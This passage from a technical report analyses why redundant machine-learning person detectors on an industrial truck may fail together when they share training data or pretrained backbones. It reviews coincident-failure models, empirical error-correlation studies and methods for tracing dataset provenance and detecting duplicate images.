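The formula gives the effect of ρ but does not explain where the correlation comes from. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before Knight and Leveson reported their experiment, partly explains it. Eckhardt and Lee consider all the programs that programmers might write for one specification and define θ(x) as the proportion that fail on input x, so θ(x) measures how difficult the input is. Two teams that work separately are, in effect, drawing two programs at random from this population.

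On one fixed input, the two programs fail together with probability θ(x)², exactly as independence requires. The system, however, meets many inputs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so over all inputs:

P(both fail) = p² + Var[θ(X)]

Here X is a randomly chosen input and p is the average of θ(X). The variance is zero only if every input the system can receive is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. Otherwise, separately written programs fail together with a probability greater than p² on average, even though neither team has influenced the other. When one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

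An example with two coins shows how a shared condition can correlate outcomes. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the coins are independent within each condition. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent overall.

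The effect can be much larger. Littlewood describes a similar hardware model by Hughes, with operating environments in place of inputs, and applies it to an emergency cooling system with two pumps. Suppose each pump fails one time in ten. If this chance is the same in every environment, both pumps fail one time in a hundred. If one environment in ten stops every pump of that type and the others stop none, both fail one time in ten, so adding the second pump does not lower the system's failure rate.

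Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how unequal input difficulty affects programs that vote. They had no data on real difficulty, so they assumed a plausible pattern in which no program fails on about 99% of inputs and at most 10% of programs fail on any one of the rest. Under that assumption, five programs voting by majority would fail about a hundred times less often than one program, while the independence formula predicted an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen programs, compared with five under the independence formula.

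Voting can even do harm, because on an input that 60% of the possible programs get wrong, each additional pair of voters makes a wrong majority more likely. The truck avoids this problem because it brakes if either detector reports a person. Adding a detector therefore can't increase its misses, although it can add false alarms.

These results are averages over all the pairs of programs that teams might have produced. A particular pair may do better than average, and two programs whose failures never overlap would do better than independent programs. Eckhardt and Lee compare drawing such a pair to getting two heads in two coin tosses, which doesn't prove the coin is biased. The truck's engineer has one pair of detectors, and the model gives a reason to expect their errors to be correlated but no estimate of how many errors they share.

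### Teams that use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the teams to use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. If method A fails on input x with probability θA(x) and method B with probability θB(x), the joint failure probability is:

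P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov[θA(X), θB(X)]

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It equals the Eckhardt–Lee variance if the two difficulty functions are identical. If it is negative, the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

For example, suppose one detector misses a tenth of the people in dark scenes and nobody else, while a monitor of another type misses a tenth of the people in glaring light and nobody else. Each kind of scene makes up 1% of the total, and the two never overlap. Each detector then misses 1 person in 1,000, but they never miss the same person. This is the best possible result, but independent detectors would both miss only one person in a million. Most of the practical benefit of using different methods comes from reducing a large positive covariance towards zero.

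### Adding a common origin

Both models still assume that the teams draw their programs separately. The truck's suppliers didn't, because they started from the same backbone. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) analyses a close parallel, in which developers debug two versions with one shared test suite. The suite exposes some faults in both versions and leaves others undiscovered in both, so the versions no longer fail independently even on a fixed input. The joint failure probability gains a third term, the average over inputs of a variance across the possible test suites.

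Popov and Littlewood suggest that their method could cover any kind of commonality, such as a mistaken instruction sent to every team, but leave the details to future work. *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) later generalised both earlier models to cover common influences on development. This report derives the formula below by applying Popov and Littlewood's algebra to shared data and pretrained weights.

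Let Z be the origin that the two suppliers share, such as one backbone out of all those they might have chosen. Let θ(x, Z) be the probability that a model built from Z fails on input x. Failure remains uncertain even when x and Z are fixed, because the suppliers do some of the work separately, for example by adding their own images. The derivation assumes that, given x and Z, the two models fail independently and with the same probability θ(x, Z). It also assumes that the choice of backbone does not affect which people the truck meets.

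For a fixed input and a fixed origin, the models then fail together with probability θ(x, Z)². Averaging over the possible origins gives m(x)² + Var_Z[θ(x, Z)], where m(x) is the average failure probability on input x. Averaging again over the inputs splits the first part as Eckhardt and Lee did:

P(both fail) = p² + Var_X[m(X)] + E_X[Var_Z θ(X, Z)]

The second term comes from input difficulty. The third is the average over inputs of the variance due to the common origin, which is large when the choice of backbone strongly affects whether a model can handle a given input. If the suppliers drew their origins separately from the same set of possibilities, the third term would be zero and the other two would stay the same, so the third term is the increase in the combined failure rate caused by sharing an origin.

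The result depends on the assumption that the detectors' errors are independent for fixed x and Z. If both suppliers also tuned their detectors on the same public benchmark, Z should include that benchmark too. An analyst who leaves it out will probably underestimate the joint failure rate.

### A worked case with hard inputs

Suppose 1% of the people the truck meets are hard to detect, like the worker kneeling in a hooded coat. A detector misses each of them with probability 0.1 and never misses anyone else, so p is again 0.001. If the two detectors have separate origins, both miss a person with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the figure for independent errors, solely because some people are harder to detect, and it already uses up the truck's entire SIL 2 allowance.

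Now suppose the suppliers share a backbone, and the backbone alone determines whether a detector detects a given hard person. One in ten possible backbones fails on that person, and if the shared backbone is one of these, both detectors miss. The probability that both miss is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the truck's allowance and no better than a single detector. In the three-term formula, p² contributes 1 in a million, input difficulty 99 in a million and the common origin 900 in a million.

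Real backbones probably fall between these cases. The partial case in the table assumes that one backbone in five makes a hard person difficult to detect, so that each detector built on it misses that person with probability 0.5, and that the other four cause no misses.

| Source of the misses | Both detectors miss | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All people equally hard to detect | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 1% hard, separate origins | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
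| 1% hard, shared backbone partly decides | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 1% hard, shared backbone fully decides | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

Each detector misses 1 person in 1,000 in every row, so tests of the detectors one at a time would not distinguish the rows.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an average over possible backbones, so it can describe very different fleets. Every backbone might fail on its own tenth of the hard people, so each truck would have the average risk. Or one backbone in ten might fail on all of the hard people, and trucks with that backbone would miss 1 person in 100 while the others would miss nobody. In the second fleet, a test with enough hard people would expose the bad backbone even if the engineer tested only one detector.

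Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all this, because the chance of a joint failure varies with the input. The case with separate origins supports them. On the truck's usual mix of people, ρ is about 0.1. If an engineer tested the same detectors only on people who are hard to detect, each would miss 10% and both would miss the same 1%, as independence predicts. ρ would then be zero, even though the detectors would be unchanged and would still miss some of the same people.

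The engineer also can't tell from one measured ρ how much of the correlation comes from the backbone. A ρ of 0.5 could mean that a shared backbone partly decides the misses, as in the table, or that two unrelated detectors each miss half of a smaller group of people who are very hard to detect. To separate the two explanations, the engineer needs to test detector pairs with a common origin and comparable pairs without one, all on the same inputs.

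### Accuracy against independence

A shared backbone can still be the safer choice if it makes both detectors more accurate. Suppose two detectors with separate, weaker backbones each miss 4 people in 1,000 and have a ρ of 0.1. Both will miss the same person about 414 times in a million. Two detectors on one good public backbone might each miss 1 in 1,000 with a ρ of 0.3, which lowers the combined figure to about 301 in a million. Choosing between these pairs by ρ alone would therefore select the less safe one.

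Popov and Littlewood found a similar trade-off in testing. If test suites are expensive to write but cheap to run, developers may do better to combine two suites and run both versions on the combined suite. This makes the versions more alike but removes more faults from each. If running the tests is the main expense, a separate suite for each version looks better.

Back-to-back testing, which compares the outputs of different versions, can make each version more accurate without making the combined system safer. Popov and Littlewood show that this comparison never exposes a coincident failure if versions that fail together always give the same wrong answer, as two detectors do when both miss a person.

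In the pair with separate origins, each detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and both miss 1 in 10,000. Suppose engineers tested the detectors against each other exhaustively and could correct every disagreement without side effects, which is optimistic for a trained network. Each detector would then miss only 1 person in 10,000, and both suppliers' test reports would show a tenfold improvement. The truck would still fail to brake for 1 person in 10,000, and ρ would have risen from 0.1 to 1.

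## Judging how strongly shared data and backbones correlate errors

The truck's two detectors can stay within their SIL 2 allowance only if ρ is no more than about 0.1. The three-term formula shows that a common origin raises the joint failure rate, but the value of ρ for a real backbone or set of photographs has to be measured in experiments. Most experiments so far have used image classifiers, which choose one label for a whole picture, rather than person detectors. When these experiments give a value for ρ, it is usually much closer to 0.6 than to 0.1.

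### How a common origin leads to the same misses

The truck's detectors miss the kneeling worker because of a gap in the public photographs. A data filter can create the same kind of gap without anyone noticing. For example, software that removes dark or blurred photographs from a web collection also removes most photographs of people standing in dim aisles. A supplier's own images can fill the gap, but only if they happen to include what the public photographs lack.

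Two detectors that never learned about a posture may still respond to it differently, partly by chance. Wrong labels in shared training data, such as missing boxes around people on ladders, make shared errors more likely because they teach both detectors the same mistake. If the same annotators also left these boxes out of the test labels, a detector that ignores a person on a ladder is scored as correct, and the test results don't show the shared failure.

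Detectors can also learn misleading cues, known as spurious correlations. If nearly everyone in the warehouse photographs wears a high-visibility vest, a network can reduce its training error by looking for the vest. If both detectors learn this cue, they will seem to work well but may both miss a visitor in a dark coat.

A shared backbone adds a further problem if both suppliers freeze its weights and train only the parts they add. If the backbone produces identical features for images of a kneeling worker and a wrapped pallet, each detector must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Wrapped pallets are far more common than kneeling workers, so training will push both detectors towards "goods", and both will miss the worker. More fine-tuning data cannot help either detector tell the two images apart while the backbone stays frozen.

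In practice, the two sets of features are more likely to be very similar than identical. A later layer can in principle separate them, but it may need many labelled examples of kneeling workers to do so. A supplier can also recover a lost distinction by retraining the backbone's weights, but only if its images contain the right examples.

### Small networks with the same or separate training images

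Gottschalk and colleagues measured the effect of shared data directly. They trained pairs of small networks on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny colour pictures of animals and machines in ten classes. The two networks in a pair trained on either the same images or two sets with no images in common. They also had the same or different architectures (two or three main layers), and the same or different rules for setting their random starting weights. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

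The table compares pairs that shared all three things and pairs that shared none of them. The last column is calculated from the other two using the formula for the joint failure rate.

| Training images | ρ | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| EMNIST, separate | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10, same | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, separate | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

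Nearly all of the change in ρ came from whether the models were trained on the same images. In both cases, ρ stayed within 0.01 of the corresponding value in the table, regardless of architecture and starting weights.

Training the two networks in a pair on separate images lowered their error correlation, ρ, but did not make them fail together less often. On EMNIST, pairs trained on separate images were both wrong as often as pairs trained on shared images. On CIFAR-10, they were both wrong more often because each network was less accurate.

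The loss of accuracy also makes the result harder to interpret. Gottschalk and colleagues state that they trained every network on only half of the images, so that pairs with the same data would have no advantage. Accuracy should then be about equal whether or not a pair shares data, but it differs by 1.5 percentage points on EMNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10. The paper does not explain the difference, so it is unclear how much of the fall in ρ came from separating the images.

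The separate sets of images also came from one collection, with the same sources and labelling rules, so these networks still had a common origin. Two suppliers that photographed different warehouses and wrote their own labelling rules might have a ρ lower than 0.58, but this experiment did not test that.

The researchers then sorted the test images into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined confidence. In the most confident group, ρ was 0.99 or 1.0 for every combination. In the least confident group, it was between 0.23 and 0.45. So when both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. The most confident group probably contained few errors, and some of them may come from faulty test labels, since a letter that the annotator misread counts as an error for both networks. Still, the pattern weakens the case for using a second network as a monitor.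 A system can treat low confidence in the primary model as a warning sign, so a second model is most useful when the primary model is confidently wrong, and these second networks helped least in that situation.

Another experiment gave five networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits. Their errors had an average ρ of about 0.25, lower than any value in the table. But the task was different, and the individual networks were only 70% to 82% accurate.

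### Larger classifiers trained on ImageNet

A ρ of around 0.6 also appears in much larger networks. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers of many designs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% that would be expected if their errors were independent.

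The models were wrong on 24.4% of the images on average. If every model had exactly this error rate, 85% agreement would mean that both models in a pair were wrong on about 17% of the images, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. That gives a ρ of about 0.6. A monitor of this kind would then also be wrong on about 69% of the images that the primary model got wrong.

All 66 models were wrong on 4.7% of the images. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that the models do not err independently on hard images. They considered a simple explanation in which some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent. On the average figures, each model would then fail on about 69% of the hard images, and the chance that all 66 failed on a particular one would be less than one in a billion. Some of the 4.7% may be mislabeled, but a truck with dozens of such models as monitors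 would have had no warning on the others.

These figures cannot separate the effect of image difficulty from the effect of a common origin, because all the models learned from ImageNet. A comparison with people helps. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) tested sixteen standard ImageNet classifiers on pictures that human volunteers had also classified. Most of the pictures were deliberately unusual. Some showed only an object's edges, some only its black silhouette, and some combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The paper measured shared errors with κ, which is 0 when errors overlap as much as expected by chance and equals ρ when both classifiers fail equally often.

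The classifiers made very similar errors whatever their design. On the edge pictures, the highest κ was 0.793, between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer one with a different pattern of connections. On the pictures with conflicting textures, κ was 0.711 between ResNet-50, a standard network, and CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system. On the same pictures, the average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50.

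If the pictures were inherently hard, people and networks should have failed on the same ones. They mostly did not, so much of the overlap between the networks must come from something the networks share and people lack. It could be the ImageNet images, their labels, the way the networks learned from those labels, or the convolutional design of all sixteen, which scans the image with small filters. The experiment does not show which, and unusual pictures may exaggerate the effect. The result still counts against a supplier of the truck who might argue that any two detectors would miss the kneeling worker because the worker is hard to see. A person watching the same video might spot the worker at once.

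### Changing the architecture, the objective and the data

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, paired a typical ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, with models from a collection of 82. Some differed only in their random starting weights. Others differed in training settings, architecture or training objective, or were trained on a different large dataset. The objective is the quantity that training is designed to improve, such as the share of correct labels or how well the model matches pictures with captions. Most comparisons used only models that were right on 74% to 78% of the ImageNet test images, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result.

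For each pair, the researchers counted the images on which exactly one model was right. On such images, one of the truck's detectors could make up for the other. The count rose in the order listed, from new starting weights to new data. Data also mattered more than architecture in the small networks of Gottschalk and colleagues.

The model that differed most from the ResNet-50 was ALIGN, which had learned to match images with text. The ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of the images correctly, ALIGN 75.5%, and the two combined 83.4%. This large gain does not show that their errors were independent. If they were, both models would be wrong on about 6% of the images, but the combined accuracy shows only that both were wrong on no more than roughly 17%. The true figure is probably well below 17%, because the combined system sometimes followed the wrong model when the other was right.

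The experiment does not fully separate data from objective. The pairs with the fewest shared errors tended to differ in both, so an engineer cannot tell from these results how much a monitor would gain from new data alone. Some evidence suggests that data matter on their own. A version of CLIP, another model trained on images with text, did better on man-made objects, whereas the ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural subjects. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP's training images came from an independent and very different collection process. Models that differed only in architecture showed no such division by subject.

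A monitor often has to run on a small computer, which makes it less accurate than the primary model. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which accurate classifiers rarely failed on images that less accurate ones got right. If the same holds here, a small, conventionally trained monitor would catch few of the primary model's errors. Differently trained models gave better results in their own experiments, where adding only models below 78% accuracy to one at 82.9% raised the combined accuracy to as much as 86.7%.

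Li and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared their errors on 500 others. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of simpler networks, decision-tree methods and logistic regression. This need not contradict the finding that architecture matters little, because these methods differ far more from one another than two convolutional networks do. Most of them would also make poor person detectors, and Li and colleagues did not try to make any of the models accurate. They used a correlation coefficient called φK, whose values cannot be used in the formula for the joint failure rate.

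More recently, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared the internal features of 64 vision models, instead of their errors, on images from 23 datasets. Two models count as similar if their features place the same images close together. The training objective affected similarity more than architecture or size did. Models trained on images with text had the most similar features, even when their architectures and training data differed. Two suppliers that use different image-text backbones may therefore have less diverse models than their documents suggest.

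Training data seemed to matter less in this study than in the others, but it mostly compared dataset sizes. Objective and data also varied together again, since all the models trained on the largest datasets were image-text models. Less diverse training data did have a noticeable effect. Similar features do not prove shared errors, since models with different features can give the same answers. Geirhos and colleagues mention a study that found surprisingly similar errors in networks trained with and without labels, so changing the objective does not guarantee that errors will differ.

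Ciernik and colleagues also found that the similarity between models depends on the images used to test them. They compared how pairs of models ranked by similarity on different datasets. The average correlation between two datasets' rankings was 0.756, and it was lower for unusual subjects such as aircraft types and medical scans. A supplier's evidence that two backbones differ on ordinary photographs is therefore only a rough guide to how they differ on images of warehouse aisles.

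### What fine-tuned models inherit from a backbone

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned eight public backbones on each of four image datasets, covering everyday objects, satellite pictures, handwritten digits and clothing, and recorded the average error rate of each of the 32 resulting models. A backbone that did well on one dataset generally did well on the others. For example, two backbones from the VGG family had lower error rates than two from the ResNet family on all four datasets. The researchers take this as support for their warning about inherited defects.

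This is a correlation between average error rates, with one pair of numbers for each of the eight backbones. It cannot measure whether two models fail on the same input, because a model for satellite pictures and a model for clothing never receive the same image. The result is useful to an insurer because a weak backbone may raise claims from many customers at once. For the truck, it shows that a weak backbone could make both detectors worse, but not that they would miss the same people.

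*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) examines whether the same individuals get bad outcomes from every system that makes decisions about them, which is closer to the problem with the truck. A job applicant whom every employer's software rejects is in much the same position as a worker whom both detectors miss. On algorithmic fairness benchmarks, sharing training data reliably made such repeated bad outcomes more common. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. An assessor who compares only the miss rates for men and women, or for tall and short people, could therefore underestimate how often two detectors miss the same person.

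Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects in the same work, which depended heavily on how the developers adapted the model to their task, for both images and text. This fits the argument about frozen features but does not establish that freezing was the cause. An assessor who learns that two suppliers used the same backbone should therefore also ask which weights each supplier retrained and on what data.

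Several studies have traced specific weaknesses from a pretrained model to models derived from it. According to *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), biases tend to survive fine-tuning even when the new training data do not contain them. Fine-tuning a detector on clean data therefore does not guarantee that it is free of its backbone's faults. The paper adds that public pretrained models probably contain undocumented biases.

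Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, agree that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but found that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with almost no loss of performance. This held both for biases caused by misleading cues and for those caused by having too few examples of some groups.

The two results are compatible if a bias persists until new data contradict it. In the vest example, a few hundred ordinary warehouse photographs might not fix the problem, while a few hundred photographs of people without vests might. But the supplier has to know about the problem to choose the right photographs. If only one of the truck's suppliers makes the correction, its detector can detect people the other misses, so the assessor needs to know which weaknesses each supplier looked for.

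A detector does not inherit every weakness from its backbone. *Position bias* is a model's tendency to rely on where things appear in an image, which could matter if training photographs usually show people upright and near the centre. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports slightly less of this bias in fine-tuned models than in models trained from scratch. Training from scratch also reduced accuracy more on datasets with a strong position bias than on others. A supplier that dropped its public backbone to make its detector independent of the other supplier's could therefore end up with one that relies more on position and misses more people.

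These studies examine what one model inherits, but the truck's engineer needs to know how often two models fail together. Two models that inherit the same weakness are likely to fail together on the images that trigger it, but the effect on ρ depends on how common those images are. None of the backbone experiments described here gives a ρ for two person detectors built on the same backbone, or for a comparable pair built on separate backbones.

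### Whether errors converge as models improve

If more accurate models also become more alike, redundancy will lose value just as individual detectors become good enough to use. Some researchers think the features of large models converge as performance improves, regardless of their training data and objectives. Ciernik and colleagues tested part of this idea. They found many pairs of accurate models with quite different features on ImageNet, which covers a wide range of subjects, but none on datasets limited to one kind of subject, such as flowers.

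They suggest that a narrow task offers fewer ways to reach the right answer than varied scenes do. Detecting people in warehouse aisles may be closer to the narrow case. If so, two accurate detectors could have similar features even without a common origin. Nobody has shown that this happens for the truck's task, or that similar features would lead to the same misses.

The evidence from errors is just as unsettled. Raw agreement is a poor guide to error correlation because it rises with accuracy even when errors are independent. Two independent models that are each right 99% of the time agree on about 98% of images. Mania and colleagues examined 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers from an automated search, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. On average, pairs agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% under independence. This implies that both models in a pair were wrong on about 2% of images,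 nineteen times the rate for independent errors, and that ρ was again about 0.6.

So ρ was about the same for models that failed on 24% of images as for models that failed on 3%. ρ could still depend on accuracy, because the two groups were tested on different datasets, and the CIFAR-10 models, all variants from a single search, were probably more alike than the 66 ImageNet models. A fair test would measure ρ for the same pairs of models, on the same images, as the models became more accurate.

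Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that, among models of similar accuracy, some pairs shared many more errors than others, depending on their training. This shows at least that accuracy alone does not determine how much two models' errors overlap.

### Applying the results to detectors that rarely fail

The truck's suppliers may share only some of their training images, but Gottschalk and colleagues compared only identical training sets and sets with no images in common. None of the experiments described here increases the overlap in steps, say from 0% to 25%, 50% and 75%, with modern detectors. An engineer therefore has no basis for claiming that halving the shared images would halve the effect. A few shared images could matter a great deal if they are the only ones that show people kneeling.

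Detectors also differ from classifiers in using a score threshold, which affects ρ. A detector scores each possible person and reports those above the threshold. If the supplier lowers the threshold, the detector misses fewer people but raises more false alarms. Two detectors can therefore have a different ρ at each setting, without any change to their weights. At a low threshold, they miss only people who receive very low scores, and a shared blind spot would tend to produce low scores from both detectors.

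Without measurements of the truck's own detectors, 0.6 is a reasonable first guess for ρ. It is close to the value for the ImageNet classifiers and slightly below the values for small networks trained on the same images. At 0.6, the joint misses would be six times the truck's allowance. But the guess comes from classifiers that were wrong on between 3% and about 30% of their test images. Each of the truck's detectors misses only 0.1% of people, and ρ could be quite different at that rate.

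Each detector has some misses that it always shares with the other detector and some that are its own. If, out of a million people, each detector misses 600 because of a shared blind spot and 400 for unrelated reasons, the error correlation ρ is about 0.6. If the suppliers then fix nine-tenths of the unrelated misses and leave the blind spot alone, each detector misses only 640 people, but ρ rises to about 0.94. Both detectors still miss the same 600 people, so the truck is almost no safer. If the suppliers instead fix nine-tenths of the shared misses, each detector misses 460 people, ρ falls to about 0.13, and the joint misses fall to about 60.

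The first outcome is quite possible if both suppliers keep improving their detectors with the same public images, because those images lack the examples that would expose the blind spot. The second outcome requires photographs of the people both detectors miss, and a supplier that tests only its own detector cannot tell which people those are.

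## Tracing the datasets and backbones that two models share

The common origin is known in the truck example, but on a real project the engineer has to work it out from the suppliers' records, which may be incomplete. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, lack information about their ancestry. Tracing origins shows which common causes the dependent failure analysis has to cover and which postures, clothes and lighting deserve extra testing, but it doesn't give the engineer a value for ρ.

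### Following each model back to its sources

First, each supplier lists everything that shaped its detector: all sets of training images, the people or software that labelled them, any models that filtered them, all pretrained weights, and any public benchmarks used to tune the detector. Each entry needs a version and a date, because the same name can refer to different sets of images. For instance, LAION-400M is a public list of links to about 400 million captioned web images, but the copy used in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) held only 377 million because some links were missing or broken.

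The engineer then traces each entry back, source by source, to the original photographs. If the trail stops before that, the engineer records "unknown" rather than "none". Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) traced published healthcare models this way in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*. At least four of the models relied on PLIP, a model for medical images trained partly on LAION-5B, a web collection in which investigators later found illegal pictures. The whole search took more than 60 hours, including at least two for each dependent model, but the work is modest when there are only two detectors to trace.

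Next, the engineer compares the two lists. Anything on both is a common origin, however far back it lies. The table shows two invented suppliers with no dataset or backbone name in common. DINOv2 is a public backbone from Meta, and OpenCLIP is a family of public models trained on images paired with text, in this case from LAION.

| | Primary model | Monitor | Where the trails meet |
|---|---|---|---|
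| Backbone | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | Meta used ImageNet to select DINOv2's images, and LAION contains some ImageNet photographs |
| Public photographs | COCO | LVIS | The photographs are the same |
| Supplier's own photographs | People drew the boxes | A detector trained on COCO drew the boxes | COCO's labels |

Finally, if the suppliers can provide their images, the engineer compares the images themselves, since even a careful list can miss copies.

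### Overlaps that dataset names conceal

LVIS adds labels for more than a thousand kinds of object to photographs from COCO. According to *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025), TextCaps similarly adds captions to photographs from Open Images, another large public collection. A detector trained on COCO and one trained on LVIS learn from the same people in the same postures, so a posture that is rare in one dataset is rare in the other. The two datasets may contain different labelling mistakes, because different annotators labelled them.

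Web collections overlap on a larger scale. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) combined images from LAION, COYO and several smaller sources in *MONET*, but left out DataComp-1B, another very large collection, because it overlaps heavily with LAION and COYO.

Overlap is harder to spot when the copies are not identical. Websites resize, crop and watermark each other's pictures, and a dataset collected from the web can include every version. The same problem arises with video. If two suppliers license the same warehouse footage and one uses the odd-numbered frames while the other uses the even-numbered ones, their datasets have no files in common, but their models are trained on images of the same few workers.

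Datasets can come from the same source without sharing any images. According to Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, the small benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes or images in common. Both are samples from Tiny Images, a set of about 80 million pictures collected through search engines. Ramos and colleagues list COCO, Flickr30k, Open Images and ImageNet's test photographs as coming from the photo-sharing site Flickr. People tend to post photographs they like, and few of those show a worker crouching behind a rack.

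Filming in the same place has a similar effect. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, each contain training and test images from the same locations. Two suppliers who film in one customer's warehouse will likewise record the same racks, lamps and uniforms, even if they film on different days.

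Two detectors trained on different photographs can still be linked if the same model labelled both sets. MONET, for example, includes bounding boxes that a YOLO detector drew for COCO's 80 object classes. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that people are slow to find the errors automatic labelling models make, because those errors are unpredictable. If two suppliers train their detectors on boxes from one such model, any person that model missed counts as background in training both.

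Distillation creates a similar link. Developers train a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024) describes a compact network trained this way. Two students of one teacher may differ in architecture and share no weights, but both have learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs, including its errors. Suppliers have good reason to distill a monitor that must run on a small computer, so the engineer should ask specifically about distillation.

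### Shared filters and reference sets

Suppliers are least likely to list a filter that someone else used to choose the training images. Meta assembled DINOv2's training data by picking web images that resembled those in established reference datasets. Meta acknowledges in *Evaluating the fairness of computer vision models* (2023) that this may have repeated the reference datasets' biases, and names ImageNet, a major reference in which certain groups of people are underrepresented. A supplier that chose DINOv2 to avoid ImageNet would therefore still have a link to it.

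OpenCLIP depends indirectly on CLIP, an earlier image-text model from OpenAI, because its developers used web data that others had filtered with CLIP. The filter keeps a picture if CLIP rates it as a match for its caption, so it can discard pictures that CLIP wrongly rates as mismatches. Suppose CLIP doesn't recognise a kneeling figure in a hooded coat as a person. The filter may then discard a photograph of one with the caption "warehouse worker", and every backbone trained on the filtered data will lack that photograph, even though none of them contains CLIP's weights. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training images, so the dependence can't be traced further back.

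Meta compared DINOv2 and OpenCLIP with SEERv2, which was trained on uncurated Instagram pictures. All three models recognised nurses more reliably when annotators perceived them as women. The gap was 16.9 percentage points for DINOv2, 21.4 for SEERv2 and 23.9 for OpenCLIP. The models made the same kind of error even though their datasets were collected in different ways. Since SEERv2's pictures were not filtered, filtering cannot be the only cause. The original photographs may already carry much of the bias.

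Two datasets filtered with the same general quality scorer are also likely to lose the same kinds of images, whatever their sources. Aubin and colleagues, for example, removed small images from LAION and COYO, along with images that an automatic scorer rated low for visual appeal. About 91 million of some 2.8 billion images, roughly 3%, remained.

### Comparing the images

The test that takes the least computation is comparing file hashes. A file hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's exact contents. If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. Any change to the file changes the hash, so a photograph saved again at a slightly lower quality no longer matches. Comparing web addresses takes about as little computation and also misses copies, because the same picture can appear at many addresses.

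A perceptual hash can match images that differ slightly. Aubin and colleagues used a version that turns the image grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and expresses it as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. For each of the 64 coarsest patterns, it records one bit, which shows whether the pattern's strength is above or below the median. The distance between two images is the number of bits that differ. At distances of up to 4, they found re-encoded copies with slight changes in size or colour.

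This method can miss real copies, because a crop, a mirror image or a colour shift can change so many bits that the copy looks unrelated. It can also match unrelated pictures with similar layouts, which may differ by only a single bit, as pictures of a bee, a bird and a coffee mug did, each on a plain background. Images from a fixed warehouse camera all have nearly the same layout, so an engineer should expect many false matches there.

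Copy-detection embeddings can handle heavier alterations. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network calculates from an image, much like the features of a backbone. The best-known network for this is SSCD, introduced in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022). During training, software crops, blurs, recolours and adds text to each image, and the network learns to give all versions of an image similar embeddings. A further term in the training objective pushes the embeddings of different images apart.

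That last step is why an ordinary backbone is a poor substitute. A classifier benefits if two different photographs of forklifts have similar features, but a copy detector has to tell them apart. Pizzi and colleagues tested both kinds of network on a benchmark in which 10,000 of the 50,000 query images were true copies. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network finds more copies with fewer false matches. SSCD scored 56.8, while SimCLR, a general-purpose network trained on the same ImageNet pictures, scored 13.1.

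Aubin and colleagues ran these methods one after another. After they had removed duplicates within each source, perceptual hashing found another 1.94 million duplicates in a combined pool of 118.6 million images. SSCD then found 5.22 million more that hashing had missed.

Suppliers who refuse to exchange photographs may agree to exchange hashes or embeddings, which can be compared only if both suppliers compute them with the same software and settings. The engineer still needs to see a sample of the matching pairs of photographs.

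### Choosing a threshold and estimating missed matches

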